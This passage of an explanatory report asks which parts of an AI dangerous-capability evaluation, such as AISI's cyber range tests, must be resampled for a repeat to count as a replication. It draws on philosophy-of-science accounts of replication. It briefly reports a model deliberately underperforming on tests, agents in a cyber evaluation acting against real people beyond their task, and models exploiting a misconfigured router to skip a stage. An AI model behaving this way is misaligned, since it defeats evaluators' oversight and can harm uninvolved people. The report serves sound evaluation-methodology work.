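# Which parts of an AI dangerous-capability evaluation must be resampled for a repeat to count as a replication

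## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what does repeating one involve?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can perform tasks that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping to design a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and some governments have set up institutes that also run them. The results inform decisions about whether to continue training a model, whether to release it, and what safeguards to add before release.

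Because the stakes are so high, other teams will want to repeat a test before they rely on its result. But a second team nearly always changes some of the evaluation's many parts, by choice or because it has to. Its result can confirm or contradict the first only if the two tests are the same in the ways that matter.

### What the evaluations are for

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators first work out how a system could cause harm, then design proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful ones. Next, they try to get the model to do those tasks. Finally, if it can, the developer takes protective action, such as withholding the model or halting its training until the risk is under control. For models that do not exist yet, developers instead look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker skills they expect to appear before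 the dangerous ones.

Developers also tend to treat failure on the proxy tasks as a sign that the model is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this inference assumes good elicitation, which means finding prompts, tools or training that bring out the model's best performance. If the evaluators elicited badly, or if the model deliberately underperformed, the test produces a false negative. A model that completes an attack has therefore shown that it can do so under the test's conditions, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have had a poor test.

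The largest developers have written this procedure into public frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer has to take further precautions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI evaluates models and safeguards during research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A developer may therefore evaluate one model several times, and the model may change between evaluations.

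The companies that build the models do much of this testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes, though they have also called for independent assessment. One outside tester is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023. Its findings also reach people other than developers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments in December 2026, after two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network.

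### One evaluation, part by part

An earlier AISI test, "The Last Ones", is a useful example because AISI has described its design and run it on many models. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full takeover of the network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI ran the test on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

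Behind those numbers stand nine parts, each of which could have been otherwise.

The first is the *model snapshot*, one fixed set of trained weights. A product name can cover several snapshots, because a developer can change the weights and keep the name. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that AISI tested two checkpoints (another word for snapshots) of Mythos Preview. The score of 3 in 10 is from the older one.

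The *task* is what the system has to achieve, in this case extracting sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI grouped the 32 steps into 9 milestones. Despite its length, The Last Ones is a single task, and its score comes from ten attempts at it. AISI also maintains a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, short exercises in which the system has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. A score on that suite averages over many different problems.

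The *prompt* is the text that tells the model what to do. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to carry out the attack, so the test did not measure whether the model would attack a network unasked. Prompts differ in how much information they include. On the harder range of December 2026, AISI gave the models only the objective. Prompting can also continue during a run. In their experiments on mathematics, software and medicine, McFadyen and colleagues used a standing message between submissions to invite the model to refine its answer or try something quite different.

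A language model on its own only produces text. The *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. For The Last Ones, AISI used a standard design called ReAct, in which the model reasons about what to do, takes an action such as running a command, reads the result, and repeats. The tools came from Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, plus some other cyber software. Long attacks exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so the set-up included context compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary.

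*Sampling settings* govern how the model generates its output. They include temperature (how random the choice of each next token, or fragment of text, is), reasoning effort, the number of attempts, and the token budget. Each attempt at The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit and expected it to do better with more. The reported score therefore applies to that budget and is probably not the best this snapshot could do.

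The *environment* is the world in which the system acts. According to The Decoder, the simulated network had four subnets and around 20 hosts. AISI left out active defenders and much of the defensive software that real companies run, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network. The test does not show how the model would perform against well-defended systems. The environment also includes feedback. In the cyber tests, models learned whether they had completed the whole task but received no signal of partial progress.

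Environments can also contain mistakes. Help Net Security reported that on the range the OpenAI models solved in December, a misconfigured router let the attacking model fake connections from inside the network and skip a stage the designers meant it to complete. If a later team corrected the router, the range would be harder to solve but have the same name.

A *run* is one attempt by one system at one task. Because generation involves chance, two runs can diverge even when everything else is the same, which is how ten runs can yield three completions and seven failures. Evaluators must decide which attempts count as runs. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to the model to 90 minutes and reran any attempt that hit the limit. Evaluators also choose how many runs to do. In AISI's comparison, Mythos Preview had ten runs at the full budget, while some older models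 had five.

The *grader* turns a run into a score. It can be a program, a written rubric, a human judge or another model. Grading was fairly mechanical for The Last Ones, since the score reflects how far the attack got along a fixed chain of steps. Other evaluations need more judgement. For one medical benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues had a second language model mark the answers against rubrics that physicians had written.

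The last part is the *summary statistic*, which condenses the runs into a reportable result. AISI's ten runs support at least two such statistics, the 3 completions in 10 and the average of 22 steps in 32. One genuine success is enough to show that the model can finish the attack at all, or perhaps two, since McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach when the model solves it in at least two independent runs, to exclude a lucky one-off. Ten runs give a much less certain estimate of how often the model would succeed. If each run had the same independent chance of success, three successes in ten would give an exact 95% confidence interval for that chance of roughly 7% to 65%.

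### What a second team might do

Suppose that another team, with AISI's help, sets out to repeat the April result. It could do any of the following and describe it as repeating the evaluation:

- take AISI's saved records of the ten runs and calculate the scores again;
- run the same snapshot ten more times and change nothing else;
- reword the instructions, or add a hint about the layout of the network;
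- put the model in a scaffold of its own;
- raise the token budget or the reasoning effort;
- rebuild the network from its description, perhaps with defenders in it;
- ask security experts to judge the records of the runs, or give credit only for complete attacks;
- test a later snapshot under the same product name, as AISI itself went on to do;
- build a different range of about the same difficulty and use that.

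Some such changes are unintended. In the summer of 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people in ways that were not part of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, before resuming them, tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. A team that reruns an April test under the October rules may therefore be testing under different conditions, even if it did not intend to change the test.

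The differences matter most when the second result disagrees with the first. Suppose the new team sees no completed attack in ten runs. If it changed nothing and the true chance of success was 30%, this would happen only about 3% of the time, so the result would be a reason to doubt that the model succeeds as often as the first score suggested. If the team had instead cut the token budget and used a weaker scaffold, those changes might explain the ten failures, and the result would be little help in judging how far to trust AISI's figure. A developer deciding whether its model has crossed a threshold would need to know which case applied.

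### Reproduction and replication

Scientists have never agreed on how to use the words "reproducibility" and "replicability". The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each of which has collected its own data. According to the report, one can in many cases expect a reproduction to match the original almost bit for bit, while a replication should agree only within the uncertainty of what the studies measure.

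Recalculating the score for The Last Ones from the saved records is a reproduction. It can catch an error in arithmetic or a fault in the scoring program, but it cannot show whether three completions in ten were typical of the model, because it uses the same ten runs every time. Doing ten new runs produces new data, which makes the work an attempt at replication.

The data of an evaluation are the records and scores of its runs. If the second team launches its ten new runs with exactly the code that AISI used, it still generates new data, so the repeat is not a reproduction. Running the evaluation again would add nothing new only if the whole set-up were deterministic, so that every run came out identical.

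Many machine-learning papers use the two words the other way round. The National Academies trace part of the confusion to the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. In 2016 it introduced badges for published articles, using "replicability" for work with the original authors' own digital materials and "reproducibility" for work with entirely new ones. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) observed in *Replication Markets* that the AI community had typically reversed the National Academies' terms. A machine-learning team that claims to have "reproduced" a result may therefore have collected new data or only rerun an existing script. This report follows the National Academies' usage.

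Their definitions separate the first item on the list above from the others, but are much less useful for distinguishing the others from one another. The committee allowed a replication to use "the same or different methods and conditions of analysis" so long as it addressed the same scientific question. It used a separate term, generalizability, for results that hold in other contexts or populations. A new scaffold could count as a different method or a different context. A later snapshot of Mythos Preview could count as the same object of study or a new one, depending on the wording of the scientific question.

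In *What is a Replication?*, a lecture to a summer school on replication, the philosopher Branden Fitelson (2026) points out that no two experiments are ever identical, if only because they take place on different days. A replication therefore can't be required to keep everything the same. Fitelson says we need a principled way to tell which differences should count when two similar studies disagree. For an AI evaluation, that means asking of each part, including the snapshot, the task and the prompt, whether a team can change it and still have a replication, or whether the change makes a new study.

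## What makes a repeat a replication rather than a new study?

Fitelson takes his principle from the *resampling account*, which another philosopher, Edouard Machery, proposed in *What Is a Replication?* (2020). Experimenters choose some parts of an experiment as examples of a larger group, and other parts because they want to study those parts specifically. On Machery's account, a team replicates the experiment if it takes new examples from the larger group and keeps everything else the same. If it changes one of the parts under study, it has done a new experiment, which Machery calls an *extension*.

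### Data, phenomena and types of experiment

Machery relies on a distinction between data and phenomena that the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward drew in 1988. Data are the records from one experiment, such as the thermometer readings a chemist writes down while a sample of lead melts. The phenomenon is the stable fact those readings are evidence for, here the temperature at which lead melts. The readings vary from trial to trial because the thermometer, the sample and the chemist all affect them. Scientists mostly care about the phenomenon, so they need to know how much their data depend on accidents of the particular trial.

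Machery also distinguishes *token* experiments from experiment *types*. A token is one particular event, involving specific people at a specific place and time. A type is a description that many tokens can fit. No token happens twice, so a replication must be another token of the same type.

This does not yet solve Fitelson's problem, because we still need to know what belongs in the description. Any two experiments share a description if it is vague enough ("a test of human reasoning"), but including the date would rule out every repeat.

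### The four components

To answer this, Machery divides an experiment into four components:

- *units*, the people, animals or objects that the experimenters test;
- *treatments*, the conditions or materials whose effects they want to compare;
- *measurements*, the procedures that turn what happens into a result;
- *settings*, the remaining circumstances, such as the place, the time and the person running the session.

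Machery's list closely resembles one that Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist, published with Karen Shapiro in 1982. They listed units, treatments, outcomes and setting. The main difference is that Machery lists the measuring procedure, while they list the variable it measures. Fitelson cites an online textbook that uses Cronbach and Shapiro's components to explain Machery's account. According to the textbook, "setting" takes some common sense to apply. A slightly warmer laboratory makes no difference to most psychology experiments but can completely change a chemical reaction. As Fitelson says, Cronbach's scheme gives us a vocabulary but leaves open which of the four components a replication may vary.

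### Fixed and random factors

Machery borrows two terms from statistics. A component of an experiment is a *random factor* if the experimenters treat the values they observed as a sample from a wider population and want their conclusion to hold for that population. It is a *fixed factor* if the conclusion is only about the values they observed.

In the textbook's example, researchers test a treatment for depression. The patients are a random factor, because the researchers want to learn about more people than those who enrolled. The treatment is a fixed factor, because the study is about that treatment and gives no information about others. The questionnaire that measures depression is also fixed. A second team that enrols new patients from the same population, and keeps the treatment and the questionnaire, has replicated the study. If the team uses a different measure of depression, it has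 extended the study.

"Random" has a narrow meaning here, because Machery is asking whether an experiment's participants represent anyone else. Many experimenters assign participants to groups at random, for instance by tossing a coin to decide who gets the treatment. That makes the groups comparable, but it does not determine whom the participants represent.

### The definition

Under Machery's definition, experiment A replicates experiment B if and only if A is a sequence of events of the same type as B and resamples some of the components of B that count as random factors, in order to assess the reliability of B.

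*The same type* means that the fixed factors keep their values and that the new values of the random factors are drawn from the same populations as the old ones.

*Resamples some* means that the second team draws new values for at least one random factor. It does not have to redraw them all.

The purpose of a replication is to assess the reliability of the original experiment, B, which is the probability that B's outcome would recur if someone drew its random factors again. B's outcome can be written as O(*f*, *r*), where *f* is the values of the fixed factors and *r* is the values drawn for the random ones. A replication keeps *f* and makes one new draw, *r*′, from the same populations, which gives O(*f*, *r*′). An extension that changes a fixed factor gives O(*f*′, *r*′) instead, and if that outcome differs from the original, the cause could be either the change to *f* or the new random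 draw.

The definition does not require the second result to agree with the first. A failed replication still counts, since replication would otherwise be of little use as a test. How close two results must be to count as agreeing is a separate, contested statistical question. The textbook mentions a review that identified more than 50 statistical approaches to it.

Reliability differs from *validity*, which is whether the experiment supports the conclusion people draw from it. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much is reliable, but its readings are wrong. The depression study might give the same result with every new group of patients and still mislead if its questionnaire measured something other than depression. Recruiting more patients would never reveal this, but using a second measure might, which is why extensions can test validity when replications can't.

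Fitelson argues that a failed replication generally undercuts the original evidence. The first result may have been due to chance in who took part, so it no longer gives much reason to believe the claim, though the claim could still be true. A failed extension leaves the original result as good evidence for what it found under its own conditions, but raises doubts about whether the finding holds elsewhere.

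### Sixty students and fifteen problems

Machery illustrates the account with a well-known experiment from *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, in which Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) tested whether people reason better about uncertain evidence when they see counts instead of percentages.

One of their problems concerns breast cancer screening. In the percentage version, 1% of women of a certain age have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of those without it. A woman tests positive. How likely is it that she has cancer? Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

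(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%.

The version with counts contains the same information. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. The counts make it much easier to see that 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also varied how much arithmetic they left to the reader. Their "standard menu" lists the three figures above. Their "short menu" gives only the number of women who have cancer and test positive, and the total number who test positive. With two formats and two menus, each problem had four versions. They wrote 15 such problems and gave them to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem in two versions, in sessions a week apart.

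An answer counted as Bayesian only if it was numerically right and the student's written working showed a Bayesian method. With percentages, 16% of answers met this test on the standard menu and 28% on the short menu. With counts, the figures were 46% and 50%.

Machery counts the students as a random factor. The formats are fixed because the study was meant to compare those particular ways of presenting the numbers. The problems are part of the treatment, as the formats are, but Machery counts them as a random factor because the conclusion is about problems of this kind and nobody has a special interest in these 15. A single component, such as the treatment, can therefore contain both a fixed factor and a random one.

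This is plausible only if there is a population of problems for the 15 to represent. Machery argues that there is one because a recipe exists for generating more. The recipe, which is easy to see in the originals, is to choose two mutually exclusive possibilities, an imperfect sign of one of them, and a set of figures, then write the problem up in each of the four versions. In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 parcels contain something broken, 16 of those 20 rattle, and 49 of the other 980 rattle too. The problem is to find the chance that a rattling parcel contains something broken, which is 16 in 65, or about 25%. A second team could write 15 problems like this one, give them to new students, and have a replication.

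Treating the problems as random makes a large difference to what the results can show. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that in all 15 problems, students reasoned in a Bayesian way least often when they had percentages and the standard menu. If the 15 were a random sample of such problems, and we leave aside chance variation among the students, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 18% of problems of this kind would break the pattern. If the problems were a fixed factor, the result would hold for those 15 and give no grounds for expecting the same of a sixteenth. (The researchers did not actually draw them at random. They took at least three from earlier studies, and random sampling is an idealisation in most experiments.)

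### A study of one patient

Machery contrasts this with research on H.M., whom Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, calls probably the best-known single patient in the history of neuroscience. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of the temporal lobe on both sides of H.M.'s brain to control his epileptic seizures. Afterwards he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported that he scored 112 on an intelligence test, somewhat higher than before the operation, but only 67 on a memory scale. When Milner examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953.

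In research of this kind, the unit is a fixed factor because the researchers want to know what H.M. himself can and can't do. They can replicate a study by testing him again on another day, or with a new list of words if the first list stood for word lists in general, but not by testing somebody else.

On Machery's account, testing even a very similar patient would extend the study of H.M., not replicate it. Scoville and Milner also described D.C., a doctor who had had a comparable operation and who "presented exactly the same pattern of memory loss". He scored 122 for intelligence and 70 for memory, and he believed he had arrived at the hospital the night before, though he had been living there for six weeks. Testing D.C. can show that the same thing happens to another person, but not whether the original measurements of H.M. were reliable.

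Scoville and Milner concluded from nine patients, including H.M. and D.C., that removing this region causes lasting memory loss whenever the surgeon cuts far enough back to damage the hippocampus. That conclusion is about people who have had the operation, so H.M. is one case among several, and a tenth patient would be another draw from the same population. H.M. is a fixed factor if the claim is about him and one value of a random factor if it is about the surgery, so we can't tell which he is from how the researchers tested him.

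### Kinds of replication and kinds of extension

Machery names replications after the component that a team redraws. He distinguishes unit, treatment, measurement and setting replications, and one study can be several of these at once. The table applies the distinction to the Salzburg experiment. It assumes that the original claim was about students who had not learned Bayes' theorem, and that the claim did not depend on who read the students' written work or on when and where the students did it.

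| Component | A new draw, so a replication | A change, so an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Another 60 such students | Professional statisticians |
| Treatments | 15 new problems from the same recipe | A new format for the numbers |
| Measurements | Different people to classify the written work | Credit for the right number alone |
| Settings | Another room in another month | A strict time limit |

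The right-hand column contains both of Machery's kinds of extension. A team can change the value of a fixed factor, such as by introducing a new format, or draw a random factor from a different population, such as by recruiting statisticians. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made the first kind of change in their second study. They replaced the counts with relative frequencies and added a third menu, to test a prediction that relative frequencies would help people no more than probabilities do. On Machery's account, this study was an extension of their first, even though the same researchers published both in one article.

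### How much has to be redrawn?

For Machery, a replication needs to resample only some of an experiment's random factors, not all four components. Fixed factors cannot be resampled, and changing one turns the study into an extension. Sixty new students given the original 15 problems would therefore replicate the Salzburg experiment, and so would the original students given new problems.

But these two replications would test different things, because a repeat tests reliability only for the factors it resamples. Testing new students can show whether the result depended on who took part, but if the 15 problems happened to be unusually favourable to counts, the new students would benefit too.

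Fitelson uses an example from astronomy to show how much this can matter. Astronomers at the Parkes observatory in Australia believed they had found a new kind of fast radio burst, a short pulse of radio waves from deep space. Other observatories could not detect it. The bursts turned out to come from the microwave ovens at Parkes, which staff tended to use at the same time each day. If the astronomers had only repeated their observations at Parkes, they would probably have seen the bursts again, so they needed a new setting to find the mistake.

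On Machery's account, redrawing some of the random factors is enough, so a repeat with the same participants and materials can still be a replication. If Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had called back the same 60 students and given them the same 15 problems, Machery argues, they would still have redrawn the setting, because time had passed and their conclusion was never meant to hold only for the original dates. This would be a weak test, since it would leave most sources of error in place and the students might remember the problems. Ten new runs of an AI evaluation with nothing else changed would also count as a replication, because they would take place at a later time.

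He also accepts that, at the other extreme, a replication may look little like the original. A team could recruit new students, write 15 new problems about parcels and exams, have different people classify the answers, and do all this years later in another building. The study would still be a replication as long as each new element came from the original population and the formats and menus stayed the same. If a team instead kept the students, the problems and the room, and only changed the counts to relative frequencies, its study would be an extension, even though it would look almost identical to the original.

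How similar two studies look is therefore a poor guide to whether one replicates the other. The textbook and Fitelson both follow the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in grading repeats by their *precision*, meaning their similarity to the original, and they rank a replication in Machery's sense as the most precise kind. That ranking can be right only if similarity means having the same fixed factors and the same populations, whether or not the particular problems and people change.

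Machery thinks psychologists are confused when they speak of "conceptual replication". They usually mean a study with similar aims to the original but importantly different methods, in contrast to a direct replication, which stays as close to the original as possible. Psychologists disagree about which is more useful. Daniel Simons has argued for the value of direct replication, while Christian Crandall and Jeffrey Sherman have argued that conceptual replications do more for scientific progress. For Machery, "different methods" covers two unlike cases, because a team that writes new problems by the original procedure is testing reliability, while a team that invents a new format is testing validity. Once these are separated, he argues, there is no general question about which sort of replication is better. Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that his account is too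 restrictive about what one can generalise from a replication.

### Who decides what the population is?

To apply this, a second team has to know which population the original experimenters had in mind, and the experiment alone can't settle that. The 60 people in Salzburg were students at the university there, but they were also young adults, people who did not know Bayes' theorem, and human beings. Their median age was 21, and psychology students predominated. Yet Gigerenzer and Hoffrage open their article by asking whether "the mind" is predisposed against Bayesian reasoning, which suggests they meant their conclusion to apply to people in general.

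Suppose a second team gives the problems to middle-aged office workers and finds no benefit from counts. If the original claim was about adults in general, the team has drawn another group from the same population, and the failure is a reason to doubt that the first result was reliable. If the claim was about students, the team has run an extension, and the first result may be reliable but apply to a narrower group than people assumed.

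Machery argues that the experimenters' intention fixes the population. It is hard to see what else could, since the same 60 people belong to all of these groups at once. Intention also decides whether a component is random. For example, according to the textbook, one can treat the investigators as part of a study's setting, as a random factor, or as irrelevant, depending on the case. The choice matters because researchers who share a theory or often publish together tend to produce similar results. A team that repeats its own study therefore gives weaker evidence of reliability than an independent, sceptical team would.

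For Machery, the status of an experiment depends on what the experimenters intended, and they must make that intention public so that others can hold them to it. One way is to include a statement of the "constraints on generality" of the findings, which Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay had already proposed in 2017 for every empirical paper. If the experimenters publish no such statement, they can wait for a repeat to fail and then say that it used the wrong people or the wrong materials and was only an extension. A critic can insist that it was a replication, and neither can prove the other wrong.

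## Is resampling the right test of a replication?

Machery starts from the original claim and asks which parts of the experiment count as samples under that claim. Other writers start from the purpose of the repeat, what we could learn from its result, or the conditions an experiment requires, and they sometimes reach a different verdict on the same study. Several critics also think that resampling does not address the most serious errors.

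### Replication by purpose

The psychologist Stefan Schmidt, in *Shall We Really Do It Again?* (2009), defined replications by their function and listed five functions. A repeat can check whether the first result was due to chance, to a flaw in the procedure (an artefact), or to fraud. It can also check whether the result holds in another population, or test the underlying hypothesis with a different experiment. Machery objects that this definition counts extensions as replications, though they do not test whether the first result was reliable.

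Fletcher and colleagues answer that Machery's account largely agrees with the functional one about what replications do and how to sort them. Their answer has considerable merit, because most of Schmidt's list translates into Machery's terms. Using new participants tests whether a result was due to chance. A new laboratory can expose some artefacts, as it did with the microwave ovens at Parkes, and an independent team is unlikely to reproduce a fabricated result. Moving to a new population and designing a different experiment correspond to Machery's two kinds of extension.

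Machery can reply that the two schemes classify studies by different criteria. Schmidt looks at why the second team did its work, but a team can have several reasons. Suppose a team gives the Salzburg problems to pensioners to see how widely the benefit of counts holds, and finds no benefit. For Schmidt, this is a replication that aims to generalise. Machery would first ask whether the original claim covered pensioners, because only then does the failure count against it. The second team's motives can't settle that question. Machery's account still depends partly on purpose, though, since his own definition says that a replication aims to assess reliability.

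### Replication by what the result could show

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any possible outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim. A positive result must be able to raise confidence in the claim, and a negative one to lower it. They call what most people take replication to be, repeating a study's procedure and seeing whether the finding recurs, "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect".

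Suppose a drug relieves depression in adults and a second team tries it on teenagers. If it works, doctors learn that it helps more people than they knew, but they will probably go on prescribing it to adults even if it fails. Because only success would bear on the original claim, the study tests how far the finding generalises and is not a replication. Machery would agree, because teenagers are a different population.

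The two accounts disagree when experimenters make a narrower claim than their colleagues would expect to hold. For example, one team might report an effect on memory "in morning sessions", although nobody thinks the hour matters, and a second team working in the afternoon might find no effect. Nosek and Errington would count the second study as a replication, because people who thought the hour irrelevant will now doubt the first result. Machery would count it as an extension that leaves the first result standing, because the first team made the hour a fixed factor.

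Nosek and Errington seem closer here to how scientists would react. But on their definition, two experts who disagree about whether the hour matters will also disagree about whether the study is a replication. Machery can reply that his account avoids this by holding experimenters to what they published, and that anyone who finds the published claim too cautious can argue for a broader one. Munger, in *Against Replication*, thinks Nosek and Errington are redefining "replication" so that social science can appear to fit the tradition of the natural sciences.

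### How little has to stay the same?

Devezer and Buzbas, in *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate*, approach the question mathematically. They write an experiment as a list of five things:

ξ = (*K*, *S*pre, *M*, *S*post, *D*)

*K* is the background knowledge, *S*pre the procedures and instruments used to collect the data, *M* the statistical model, *S*post the methods of analysis, and *D* the data. An exact replication is then

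ξ′ = (*K*′, *S*pre, *M*, *S*post, *D*′).

A replication uses new data and adds the first experiment to the background knowledge. The new data must have an equivalent structure, which includes the sample size and the population they come from. The other parts can differ in detail, but if the differences affect what one can infer, the repeat is a *non-exact replication*.

Every result has some rate at which exact replications would produce it again, which is very close to what Machery calls reliability. Devezer and Buzbas show that a long series of non-exact replications settles on the average of the rates of the experiments in the series, not on the original experiment's rate. If the original set-up gives the result 90% of the time and an altered version gives it 30% of the time, a long series split equally between the two will give it 60% of the time.

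This is a good reason to keep fixed factors fixed, and it helps explain why random factors are different. Each of the 15 Salzburg problems probably has its own success rate, but a claim about "problems of this kind" is about the average over such problems. An average over several versions of an experiment is therefore misleading unless the claim covers all those versions.

Devezer and Buzbas doubt that even exact replications can separate true claims from false ones. They simulated a community of scientists searching for a true model. In some scenarios the scientists found it but could not reproduce their results, and in others they got the same results every time without finding it. A badly designed experiment can consistently produce a false result.

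They conclude that most experiments are not ready for replication. Researchers should first vary the conditions one at a time to learn which ones the result depends on. This produces a *minimum viable experiment*, which keeps only the conditions the result needs. Formally, it is the largest set of experiments that all show the phenomenon, because more experiments qualify when they have fewer conditions to meet.

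Their example is a Roman gambler who believes that a fair game needs a Roman coin. He tries other coins and finds that metal and weight make no difference, so he drops those conditions. The coin must still be symmetrical, and each toss must be independent of the last. He must also keep the rule for when to stop tossing, because a gambler who always tosses 100 times and a rival who stops once he has seen enough may disagree about whether the same coin is fair.

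Machery takes the fixed factors from the claim, whereas Devezer and Buzbas want to discover them by experiment. If the gambler had claimed only that Roman coins are fair, Machery would call a test with a Greek coin an extension, even though the metal turns out not to matter. He can reply that scientists need to check their results long before they know every condition that matters. Devezer and Buzbas describe the minimum viable experiment as an ideal that nobody can fully reach. They also accept that repeats can estimate how often a particular result would recur, and Machery asks for little more than that. Their objection applies to people who expect a replication to settle whether a claim is true, rather than to Machery.

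### Is the dispute about words or about money?

Matarese (2022) says in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication* that Machery offers only a misleading "semantic shift". She agrees with him that some ideas of conceptual replication are misconceived. But she thinks direct and conceptual replications have different functions, and that this is reason enough to keep both terms.

Machery can accept the difference in function, because he himself separates tests of reliability from tests of validity. He objects that the old terms draw the line in the wrong place. Under the usual definitions, a replication of the Salzburg experiment would still be direct if it recruited new students but would be conceptual if it used newly written problems, although both changes only redraw a sample. One of his defenders goes further and argues that conceptual replication, as Matarese interprets it, is impossible.

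Tackett and McShane (2018) also call the choice between direct and conceptual replication a "false dichotomy", but they propose a different remedy. They recommend hierarchical models, which are statistical methods that can separately estimate how much results vary between participants, materials and laboratories. With those estimates, a researcher has less need to classify each repeat as direct or conceptual.

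How healthy a field looks can depend on how replication is defined. Halina (2021), in *Replications in Comparative Psychology*, applied Machery's account to research on whether apes and monkeys understand what others think, and found that replications were common. Someone using a stricter definition could count fewer in the same experiments.

Machery also hoped to end the argument over whether direct or conceptual replication is better by showing that it rests on a confusion. Fletcher and colleagues object that this overlooks a deeper dispute about values and about how science should distribute its resources. As Davis-Stober (2025) points out in *How can we make sound replication decisions*, research groups have limited time, money and energy. Psychologists who want more direct replication are asking their colleagues to spend more of these on checking old findings, and a definition of replication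 can't settle whether they should.

It is hard to see how Machery could deny this. He can say that a funder can at least use his distinction to know whether it would be paying for a test of reliability or a test of validity, and that the better choice will vary from case to case. Some advocates of conceptual replication agree that the choice depends on the case. Crandall and Sherman think careful exact replication is essential when a finding may lead to policy recommendations. Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack see its value when scientists want to establish that a specific treatment works. Dangerous-capability evaluations are similar because a developer may rely on one result to decide whether to release a model, so a close repeat can be worth paying for even if it adds nothing to theories of how models work.

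### Hudson's three kinds of replication

In 2021 the philosopher Robert Hudson defended conceptual replication against Machery by dividing the subject into three parts. He relies on the idea of an *operationalisation*, a concrete procedure that stands for something abstract. Psychologists who study how deeply people think about an argument might operationalise this by distracting some participants, or by telling some that the issue will affect them personally.

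In an *exact* replication, the experimenter keeps everything the same as far as possible, including how she operationalises the variables. In an *experimental* replication, she studies the same variables but operationalises them differently. In a *conceptual* replication, she changes the variables themselves and keeps only the theoretical idea.

In an example Hudson takes from Schmidt, observers time rats in a maze after hearing that some are "maze bright" and others "maze dull". The rats do not differ, but the observers record faster times for the "bright" ones because they expect those rats to be faster. Repeating the study as closely as possible would be an exact replication. Repeating it with a different strain of rat or a different maze would be an experimental replication. A conceptual replication might mislead observers into thinking that people had drunk caffeine, then check whether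 the observers recorded faster heartbeats for those people. Machery would call the caffeine study an extension.

Hudson doubts that we could conclude that the same expectation effect occurs in both studies unless one replicates the other. Machery can answer that two experiments may support one theory without either replicating the other. Hudson accepts this for general relativity, where measurements of starlight during an eclipse and observations of Mercury's orbit both support Einstein's theory but aren't replications of each other. He says the expectation studies differ from this case because they belong to a series of repeats that gradually become less exact. Belonging to such a series shows that the studies are closely related, but it doesn't explain why their relation should be called "replication".

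Hudson's scheme also has an odd consequence for the Salzburg experiment. He treats its 15 problems, in four versions each, as 60 experimental replications of one experiment. But the study was meant to compare the versions, and students did far better with counts than with percentages. If the versions are replications of one another, that difference, which is the study's main finding, looks like a failure to replicate. Machery avoids this problem by treating the formats as fixed factors.

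Hudson is more persuasive about validity. Redrawing the materials can help test both reliability and validity, although Machery says that replications test reliability and extensions test validity. Suppose a psychologist tests whether people trust doctors more than lawyers by showing them one photograph of each. People may trust the doctor more only because the doctor in the photograph has a kinder face. Gary Wells and Paul Windschitl warned in 1999 that researchers who use a single example of a category can mistake its peculiarities for those of the category, and called this a threat to validity. Repeating the study with new photographs would help reveal the mistake, and on Machery's account the repeat would be a replication if the first photographs stood for doctors and lawyers in general.

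Machery can say that the new photographs test whether the result recurs across the population, which is what he means by reliability. But if the result doesn't recur, the first experiment never supported its general conclusion, so it wasn't valid either. A replication can therefore expose at least one kind of invalidity, but it can't show that an experiment is valid, because the error may lie in something that stayed fixed. Hudson also objects that populations are often too vague to resample, which is an especially serious problem when nothing was drawn at random.

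### Errors that survive repetition

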